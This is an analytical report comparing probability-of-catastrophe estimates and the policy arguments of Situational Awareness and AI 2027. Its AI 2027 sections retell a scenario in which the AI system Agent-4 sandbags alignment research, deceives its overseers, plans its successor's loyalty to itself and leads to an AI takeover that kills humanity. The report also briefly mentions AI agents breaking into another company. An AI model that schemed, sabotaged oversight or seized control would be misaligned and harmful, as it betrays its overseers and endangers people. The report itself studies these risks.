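# What the authors of Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and Superintelligence Strategy say about the probability of AI catastrophe, and what they recommend

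## The three works and what a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

*Situational Awareness* (2024), *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and *AI 2027* (2025) are widely read works about the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people, and about how governments will or should respond. Some of their authors have also said publicly how likely they think AI is to end in catastrophe. Their numbers are hard to compare because they often measure different things. This makes it hard to check whether, as one might expect, the more likely an author thinks catastrophe is, the more they want to slow down.

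In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays totaling around 165 pages. Until that spring he had worked at OpenAI, on the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than their makers. He wrote as an insider explaining San Francisco's AI community to outsiders, and the later chapters seem aimed mainly at American national security officials.

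*AI 2027* is a scenario that narrates an imagined future with dates, supported by research supplements. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. Kokotajlo runs the nonprofit and used to work at OpenAI. He is the scenario's lead author, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The authors wanted policymakers to read the scenario but made it accessible to general readers.

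*Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, is a paper in the style of Cold War writing on deterrence, written for people who make or advise on security policy. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran the data company Scale AI.

### Some terms

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Many people who expect it soon think it will come from an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In this feedback loop, each generation of models would shorten the work needed for the next.

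Researchers don't yet know how strong that loop would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked for the probability of six years of progress (the amount made from 2018 to 2024) happening in two years. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with good forecasting records, gave 8%. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 leading researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics interviewed doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. Some direct evidence came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from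 AI models. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

A lead is the time by which a country or company is ahead of its nearest rival in AI development. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, because the leader might make several years' worth of progress in that time.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do this. Alignment could get harder as systems improve, because developers may no longer fully understand or predict what a system is doing. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains this difficulty for general readers. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Misalignment does not always lead to this,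 because developers may still be able to correct or switch off a system that pursues the wrong goals. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI broke into another company to solve a problem. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses this episode to explain what researchers fear.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People could cause one without losing control of AI, for instance by using an obedient AI to design a weapon.

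### What p(doom) measures

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started as a dark joke on P(A), the notation for the probability of an event A. Its earliest known use is a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* calls it shorthand for a "best guess", and adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

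That ambiguity can change a figure considerably. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, published several estimates. He put the probability of an AI takeover at about 20%, and the probability of extinction or something near it (most humans dying) also at about 20%. He gave about 50% to the broader outcome that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. These outcomes overlap, so the estimates can't be added together. A few days later, a newspaper headline reported only the 50%, as the chance that AI ends in "doom". A reader who takes "doom" to mean extinction would think Christiano's estimate for extinction was more than twice as high as it was.

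Figures also differ in the time they cover. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. (He was speaking for himself; Anthropic has not adopted the number, as Financial Express points out.) Other people give a figure for the period up to 2100, or give no date at all. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online collection of estimates, has a formula for putting dated figures on one clock. If P is the probability of disaster over 75 years and p the yearly risk, held constant, then

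1 − P = (1 − p)^75

because humanity has to come through each of the 75 years in turn. A 10% risk by 2100 works out at about 1 in 700 a year. With ten years in place of 75, Hubinger's 10% works out at about 1 in 95 a year, more than seven times as much. The conversion needs some care, since hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the yearly risk is constant. Most of them expect it to bunch up around the years in which superintelligence arrives. It does show that the same percentage can describe very different degrees of alarm.

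The meaning of a stated probability also depends on whether the speaker has adjusted it for other people's views. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave two figures at a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024. His own impression was that the risk is above 50%, and his estimate after allowing for the views of others was 10–20%. The adjusted figure is arguably better for deciding what to do, since other informed people may have noticed something Hinton missed, but the unadjusted figure is better for surveying a field, because an average of adjusted estimates counts the prevailing opinion many times over. The press has mostly reported the lower range, and Axios gives only that one.

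A stated probability can also depend on conditions, and quoting it without them can misrepresent how worried the forecaster is. In 2019 the AI researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes "a significant risk of harm" at 60–70% without any work on AI safety, 30–40% with a moderate amount and 10–20% in the best case. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, lists all three ranges in its table *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*.

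People also drop the conditions on a probability when they repeat it. In the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania says that Geoffrey Irving, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. The 50% estimate that Irving posted in October 2026 applies only if someone builds superintelligence.

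### Conditional and unconditional estimates

An unconditional estimate averages over everything that might happen, including what governments might do. A conditional estimate is a probability given that something specific happens, such as a race or a verified slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that governments race and a 40% chance that they agree to slow down and can verify it. She puts catastrophe at 30% if they race and at 5% if they slow down. Her unconditional estimate is

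0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

A colleague accepts both of her conditional figures but has more faith in diplomacy, and gives the slowdown a 90% chance. His unconditional estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%, or 7.5%. On a list of p(doom)s, she would look more worried about AI than he does, though they disagree only about whether diplomacy will bring about the slowdown.

Forecasters with the same p(doom) can also disagree about policy. A third forecaster might think catastrophe is 20% likely whatever governments do. His p(doom) is the same as the first forecaster's, but he thinks a slowdown would achieve nothing. The choice depends on the difference between the conditional figures, which nobody can work out from the average alone.

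Some people build their unconditional estimate out of conditional ones. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in 2021 for existential catastrophe by 2070, with six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Aligned versions are much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
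- Some deployed systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways (65%).
- This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, put his numbers into the same model in the same year and got 77%. The event, date and steps are identical, so the gap is a real disagreement about AI. Estimates can rarely be compared this directly. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

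### What groups of experts have answered

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth survey in a series that began in 2016, came out in September 2026. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extreme outcomes was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3%. The answers date from December 2024, well over a year before publication. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on.

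The question in the 2023 survey, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. This covers more than extinction and is close to the definition of existential catastrophe given above. The question did not specify a time frame.

A second group works much more closely on the subject. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers made public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and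 pandemics, and at least one respondent attributed most of their probability of extinction to such indirect effects. Critics objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who already shared a certain view, which the organisers partly conceded.

Estimates vary widely depending on who gives them. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. Globaia lists the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. The tournament figures are for extinction alone, which accounts for some of the gap between them and the surveys but can hardly account for all of it.

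Even where two groups arrive at the same number they may have answered different questions. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave 10%, and so did the more than 270 experts in a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative that NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes. With the AI Impacts median and Hubinger's figure, that makes four estimates of about 10%:

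| Who | What would happen | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger ("more than 10%") | Human extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
| Median researcher, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | None stated |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | AI progresses rapidly by 2030 |
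| MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts, in NDTV | More than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Within five years | No further safeguards |

The event in the last row would be terrible, but humanity would recover from it. Only the first two rows are estimates of existential catastrophe.

### Whether such numbers are worth anything

Many people doubt that these probabilities mean much. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives them "is really just making a wild guess", a remark Axios quotes alongside his own estimate of 10–20%. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could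 trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that predictions of doom with so little detail are not. Others have suggested that people quote a p(doom) mainly to show that they belong to the group that takes the subject seriously.

Khlaaf has a point that a 10% forecast of catastrophe is hard to check. If the catastrophe does not happen, the forecast has not been refuted, and if it does, there may be nobody left to assess it. But the same is true of any single forecast of a rare event, including those behind safety rules for dams and reactors. Engineers get around the problem by testing parts and counting near misses. AI forecasters can do a little of this, because their predictions about nearer events, such as what a system will be able to do next year, can be checked. It is unclear how far a good record on those predictions carries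 over to a question about extinction, and I would not put much weight on it.

The survey figures also shift with the wording of the question. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, argues that asking about extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens it. The answers are also not fully coherent. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% for AI in general but 10% for human inability to control AI, although the second is only one way for the first to happen. Different respondents answered the two questions, which may explain some of this.

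The framing of a question affects forecasts of dates even more. In the survey released in 2026, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and selection effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys. So it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between estimates of 10% and 15%.

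Despite these limits, a stated p(doom) still has rougher uses. It distinguishes people who think catastrophe is a remote possibility from people who expect it, since rewording the question would not change a sincere answer from 1% to 70%. Repeating a question can also show how answers change over time, as when the AI Impacts median doubled between 2023 and 2024. A stated probability also lets readers ask whether a person's advice follows from their beliefs, without assuming those beliefs are correct.

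For that last purpose, the figure has to be the person's own and has to be dated. AI Impacts cautions that the entries in its table of estimates are glimpses of people's thinking at a particular moment. Christiano's percentages are from 2023. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It would be wrong to turn that statement into a percentage, or to present the old percentages as his current view.

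Globaia left out every figure it could not trace to the speaker's own words. The same rule applies in the rest of this report, where a number counts as an author's estimate only if it can be traced to a dated statement by that author. Authors with no such number are marked "none found", however alarmed or calm they sound.

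## Situational Awareness: a solvable alignment problem and a US government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that researchers can solve alignment if they have enough time, and that the US government should take charge of building superintelligence, partly so that they get it. He argues for this in *Situational Awareness* from five premises:

1. Companies will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer, by about 2027.
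2. AGI will automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, which may take less than a year.
3. Nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, but the problem is solvable.
4. The first country to have superintelligence will be able to defeat any country without it.
5. China can compete to be first, not least by stealing American research.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the US should lead a coalition of democracies in a single government-backed project. The project should be secure enough to prevent theft, and far enough ahead of China to use part of its lead to work on safety. He thinks alignment will take time and that the threat from China limits how much time the US has, which is why so much of the essay is about the size of the lead.

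### AGI by 2027 and superintelligence soon after

Aschenbrenner gets his date for AGI by extending trends. The essay's own summary, which BMann Consulting's *Article* reproduces, has the computing power used for the largest models growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. The efficiency of the algorithms grows by about another half. Since

10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10,

the two together are worth a factor of about 10 a year, or 10,000 over four years. Four years is roughly what it took to get from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of that size by 2027 or 2028. On top of this he counts "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it work on a problem for longer. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), that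 the result would be as smart as the smartest experts and would work much like a remote employee.

The comparison with schoolchildren carries a lot of weight here. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is much less clear that 10,000 times more of it buys the same increase in ability each time. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's claim of imminent AGI depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. So far the trends have held up fairly well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review from May 2026, found most of the technological forecasts on track. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a check from March of that year, named AI revenue as his clearest miss: he had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the best figure at the time was $60 billion. (An AI model did most of the analysis for that check, so it deserves less weight.)

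Aschenbrenner imagines that once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, a company could run 100 million copies and make a decade's progress in a year. He expects this intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030. He presents this as the single most likely scenario but says he has almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

### Why he thinks alignment is solvable

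In *Superalignment*, the essay's chapter on alignment, Aschenbrenner starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that companies use on current models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, human raters could not tell whether the code contained a security hole, so training could not discourage security holes. The problem gets worse if developers also train the system by trial and error, for example to run a profitable business, because lying and fraud are sometimes profitable.

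He does not expect people to solve this directly for superintelligence. His plan has two stages. In the first, researchers align systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. He thinks they can get there by combining several partial methods:

- People can often judge work that they could not have produced themselves, and AI assistants can point them to the suspicious parts.
- A model that learns to be honest on questions people can check may stay honest on questions they can't.
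- Researchers may be able to detect lying from a model's internal workings, or read its reasoning while it still reasons in English.

He helped test the second of these at OpenAI, using a small model to supervise a larger one as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. By his account, the supervision worked across some of the gap in ability between the two models, but certainly not all of it.

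In the second stage, developers use millions of copies of these systems to work on aligning the next generation. This stage is riskier because it relies on systems whose own alignment is uncertain. Aschenbrenner asks whether people could trust what these systems told them about alignment, and whether automated alignment research would keep up with automated research on making AI more capable. He recommends that companies devote a large share of their computing power to alignment if necessary. He also recommends keeping the most advanced systems on computers with no outside connection, using other AI systems to monitor them, and leaving dangerous biology and chemistry out of their training. He concedes that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any of these barriers, and that muddling through is in some sense a terrible plan.

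Aschenbrenner worries most about the speed of AI progress. If AI went from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in under a year, researchers would have little time to learn from small failures, and the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the plan fails because it assumes alignment can be solved in time. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* he praises the essay for its candour about how near and how dangerous the technology may be. He wants some people to keep working on alignment, but thinks success in the time available is too unlikely to base a strategy on. He reads the proposal as offering nothing for any world in which alignment cannot be solved. That is a little unfair, because Aschenbrenner allows for delays, though only ones shorter than the American lead. If aligning superintelligence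 took ten years of work, a two-year lead would not be enough, and the essay has no other plan for that case.

### What the lead is for

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was. Such a lead might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, for instance by locating its submarines and sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones. In a very fast intelligence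 explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

This may be his boldest premise. Winning a war with an invention requires manufacturing and deploying weapons based on it, and superintelligence might speed up those steps much less than it speeds up research. He grants that unknown frictions could slow this down, but thinks armies without superintelligence would still be hopelessly outclassed within years.

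The lead is also where he connects risk with speed. He thinks the danger is greatest if the US and China go through the intelligence explosion side by side, because neither would dare to stop. Suppose that warning signs appear and the developers want to halt for six months, a delay he thinks may well be necessary. If the US is two years ahead, it will still be 18 months ahead when it resumes. If it is two months ahead, it will end up four months behind, in a contest where he believes that months can be decisive. A government in that position would probably carry on and hope for the best. So for Aschenbrenner the way to make slowing down possible later is to get further ahead now. (An economics paper he wrote with Philip Trammell makes a related case that faster growth can lower the total risk of catastrophe.)

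Aschenbrenner recommends extending the US lead over China both by improving security at American companies and by building more American power stations and data centres. Better security slows China down by keeping it from stealing research, and it doesn't bring superintelligence any closer. Building more speeds the US up, which also brings forward the date by which alignment has to work. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument about the value of a lead and still support the security but oppose the faster construction.

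Safety measures may also reduce the lead by less than Aschenbrenner fears. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that their effect on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. It is hard to see how that could be true of a six-month halt in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The argument is more plausible for precautions that companies could take before then.

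Aschenbrenner dismisses an early safety treaty as "fanciful" because any country that cheated for a few months might gain an unbeatable advantage. Every country would therefore be tempted to cheat and would expect the others to. He would offer China a deal only once the US was clearly going to win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

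### The government project

Aschenbrenner calls the American effort "The Project", after the Manhattan Project. In his chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the effort will be running in some form by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. The leading AI companies would agree to merge, more or less voluntarily.

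*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the government project as the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. That goes further than *Situational Awareness*, which says that literal nationalisation is possible but unnecessary. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the firms that run the largest data centres. But the government would have the final say over what the project builds and when. Most of his reasons for a government project are about control.

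One reason is espionage. If China stole a finished model, the US would immediately lose its lead. He doubts that any private company could stop China's intelligence services if stealing a model became their top priority. The US would need to vet and monitor researchers as it does people with access to military secrets, and to guard the data centres physically.

Aschenbrenner also favors a government project because of its chain of command. He writes that a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence could quite plausibly overthrow the government, whereas the United States has centuries of practice in using courts, laws and military norms to restrain those who command great force. He also thinks competing companies would find it hard to slow down together at a dangerous moment, while a merged project could decide to do so on its own. Regulation might be enough if progress were slower,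 but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to act on ambiguous evidence.

Aschenbrenner admits that the government might do the job badly, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to organise such a project. Others have since begun that work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct US government control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites Aschenbrenner's essay, raises a problem with his plan for security. A project that used existing supply chains could end up with Chinese sabotage devices built into its data centres, and moving production to the US would take years. If that is right, a project that began in 2027 would have to choose between security and speed, but the US would need both to keep the lead Aschenbrenner wants.

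Aschenbrenner also wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries to pool their resources with the US for the project, as Britain and America did for the atomic bomb under the secret Quebec Agreement. He models his offer to countries outside the alliance, including some that are not democracies, on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them.

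### His 5% estimate

Aschenbrenner gave a probability of catastrophe more than a year before *Situational Awareness*. In a footnote to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, on his blog For Our Posterity, he wrote, "I might put AI xrisk [existential risk] in the next 20 years at ~5%." He added that a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome is still incredibly high. The copy he posted to the Effective Altruism Forum is dated 29 March 2023, so the estimate runs to 2043.

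This is a tentative, unconditional estimate of something close to existential catastrophe. It matches the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 1 in 390 a year, roughly a quarter of the yearly risk implied by Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade.

Aschenbrenner's 5% can't be taken as his estimate at the time of *Situational Awareness*. In the same footnote, he says he doubts that AI will ever automate 100% of human work. He thought it more likely that AI would automate something like 90%, and believed that only full automation would transform the world. His 5% therefore includes many futures in which the dangerous kind of AI never arrives. By June 2024, he wrote that people would build superintelligence before the end of the decade.

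A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in 2023 he had given superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that all of the risk came from those futures. His 5% would then imply a conditional risk of

5% / 25% = 20%

if superintelligence arrived. If he later raised the chance of its arriving to 90% and changed nothing else, his unconditional estimate would be 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. He never published these inputs, and he may well have grown more confident about alignment during his year of working on it at OpenAI. So the estimate could have moved in either direction.

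In the essay he describes his confidence in words, and the chapters on alignment, the race with China and the government project give no probability of catastrophe of his own. He calls himself a strong optimist that alignment is solvable, and sees "a pretty reasonable shot" that the default plan for somewhat-superhuman systems will mostly work. He also says that the intelligence explosion sounds terrifying and that the world is relying far too much on luck. The quoted phrase cannot replace the 2023 figure, because one reader might take it to mean 60% and another 85%, and because it covers only the first stage of his plan.

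He also says that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, ruinous wars and dangers nobody has thought of. He also worries more about dictators, who could use superintelligence to stay in power for billions of years because a perfectly obedient robot army would protect them from coups and uprisings. It is unclear whether the "similarly bad" outcomes in his 5% include permanent dictatorship. If they do, a pause that let China win the race could raise his p(doom) by making such a dictatorship more likely. If they don't, the 5% leaves out one of his main reasons for wanting the US to win. Either way, he can oppose a pause without thinking that the risk from misalignment is small.

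In *Parting Thoughts*, the essay's last chapter, Aschenbrenner places himself between two camps. He credits the "doomers" with taking AGI seriously years before other people. But he thinks they have stopped learning from how AI systems behave and ignore the threat from authoritarian states, and he considers an indefinite pause unworkable. The effective accelerationists, or "e/accs", want AI to progress as fast as possible. He agrees with them that progress must continue, but says little else in their favor. He thinks they can dismiss the dangers only because they don't really believe in AGI and are picturing better chatbots. He calls his own position "AGI realism": superintelligence is a matter of national security, and America must lead in developing it and avoid mishandling it.

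### Whether the essay fuels the race it describes

The most serious objection to *Situational Awareness* is that it may help to create the race it warns about. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, calls its account of national security "performative", meaning that the account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Deogin draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments in the 20th century failed to do enough about threats to human existence because they came to see them as matters of national security rather than as dangers to humanity as a whole. When a government sees a technology as a threat only to the nation, the obvious response is to get it first instead of trying to restrain it everywhere.

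Applied to the essay, the objection might be that China would respond to a US project meant to achieve complete military dominance. Once the project was announced, China's leaders would conclude that coming second would leave them permanently at America's mercy, and would start a crash programme of their own. That would shrink the American lead, and with it the time for safety work. Aschenbrenner himself thinks a close race is the most dangerous situation. Someone could agree with him about alignment and still raise this objection.

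Situational Awareness came out a month before Deogin's post and doesn't answer it directly, but Aschenbrenner comes closest when he describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks some form of government project is coming whether people like it or not. The open questions are when it will start, which allies will join and how well the government will run it. He also expects China's leaders to recognize the importance of AGI without prompting from American writers, once AI revenues surge and software engineers start losing work to AI.

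Aschenbrenner calls his claim about a government project descriptive, but he also recommends the project. He writes that it is the only sane option, that an earlier start seems better and that the US must win. A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts, particularly when its readers include the officials who would have to carry it out.

Aschenbrenner has a better reply, which assumes that China's leaders will launch an all-out effort whatever the US does. In that case, an American project would provoke little that wasn't already coming, and the US would be foolish to wait. But if they would otherwise have left AI mostly to commercial companies, the project could lose the US much of the lead it was supposed to protect. Aschenbrenner says that he doesn't know the Chinese government's intentions, but that the US should plan for an all-out effort.

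*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found in May 2026 that his political forecasts were doing much worse than his technological ones. The AI companies had not merged, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. This is some evidence that the project is less inevitable than he claimed, although he predicted it for 2027 and 2028. It also counts a little against Deogin's view, because the essay had been widely read for two years without bringing the project about. The essay could still have added to the rivalry less visibly, by changing how officials in either country think about the other.

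### His investment fund

Aschenbrenner has disclosed that he makes money from AI. In the last chapter he mentions a large bet on the chipmaker Nvidia, made with borrowed money in early 2023. Patel introduced him as the founder of a new investment firm in an interview released on the same day as the essay. His own biography for a talk that September at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) says the firm focuses on AGI and names Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as its main early investors. The firm is called Situational Awareness LP, and Wikipedia's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* describes it as a hedge fund that invests in companies involved in developing AI. A course page at Aalborg University says the firm manages more than $1.5 billion.

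Longterm Wiki notes that critics allege a conflict of interest. A fund that owns shares in AI companies gains if other investors adopt its founder's forecasts, and it would also gain if Congress spent trillions of dollars on chips and power. The essay made him famous as a forecaster of AGI, which may have helped him attract investors.

But someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would probably invest in it too, so we can't tell from the fund whether he holds that belief because of his financial interest. Some of his proposals also don't suit an investor. Government control of the most valuable AI systems and a six-month halt in the middle of an intelligence explosion might each reduce the profits of the companies that built those systems.

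His financial stake is a good reason to be careful with claims that readers have to take on trust, including some of what he writes about poor security at the AI companies. He may also have a grievance against OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. His stake matters much less for the growth of computing power, which anyone can look up, or for the argument that a country two months ahead would lose its lead if it paused for six months, which readers can judge on its merits.

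## AI 2027: high estimates of catastrophe and a scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* shares much of Leopold Aschenbrenner's picture of the future, in which AI takes over AI research and the United States and China race. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, thinks catastrophe is much more likely than not. Although one of the scenario's two endings resembles Aschenbrenner's plan and turns out well, *AI 2027* doesn't recommend it.

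Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company representing whichever American developer is in the lead, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Both use AI to speed up their research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. China has stolen an earlier model and is two months behind.

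### The vote on Agent-4

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and rewarded honesty only where the trainers could check it. Its goals are to succeed at tasks and push AI forward, and it treats OpenBrain's other rules as a nuisance. When OpenBrain has it design its successor, Agent-4 plans to make the new system loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence of this but no proof. Some copies of Agent-4 get better at alignment research when random noise is added to them, which would make sense if they had been devoting part of their ability to sabotaging that research. Tools for reading the model's internal state pick up thoughts about deception and takeover, but also give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials must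 decide what to do, knowing that stopping could give China the lead.

In the race ending, which 80,000 Hours retells in a video about the scenario, the committee votes six to four to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds the far more capable Agent-5, which wins the committee's trust and spreads through the government and the military. In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, arrange a peace treaty that puts a single new AI in charge of both countries' systems. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people, and they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast in August 2026 that the weapon was only one possible mechanism. In the authors' view, humanity has already lost once misaligned AIs are running everything.

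In the slowdown ending, the vote goes six to four the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. Because the copies can no longer coordinate their lies, they contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can read its thoughts. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without someone noticing. It also speeds up AI research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

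By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead. Aschenbrenner warned that a short lead would vanish this way. In AI 2027, the US recovers by concentrating its computing power. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. OpenBrain has an aligned system by January 2028, regains the lead in February and reaches superintelligence in April.

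The slowdown lasts a few months while the race continues. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a mutual pause in December, but neither government wants to be seen giving in, and they reach no agreement. Two months later, the president chooses a strategy that AI 2027 sums up as "We win, they lose." When superintelligence arrives, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time to check it but don't get it. The alignment work on the American system happens to have succeeded. The Chinese system is misaligned, and it betrays its own government in a secret deal with the United States. The scenario ends with a world government under obvious American control.

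In the happy ending, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the aligned superintelligence, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee would ever give up that power. If it didn't, it could probably rule indefinitely, which would arguably count as an existential catastrophe. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2027* as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

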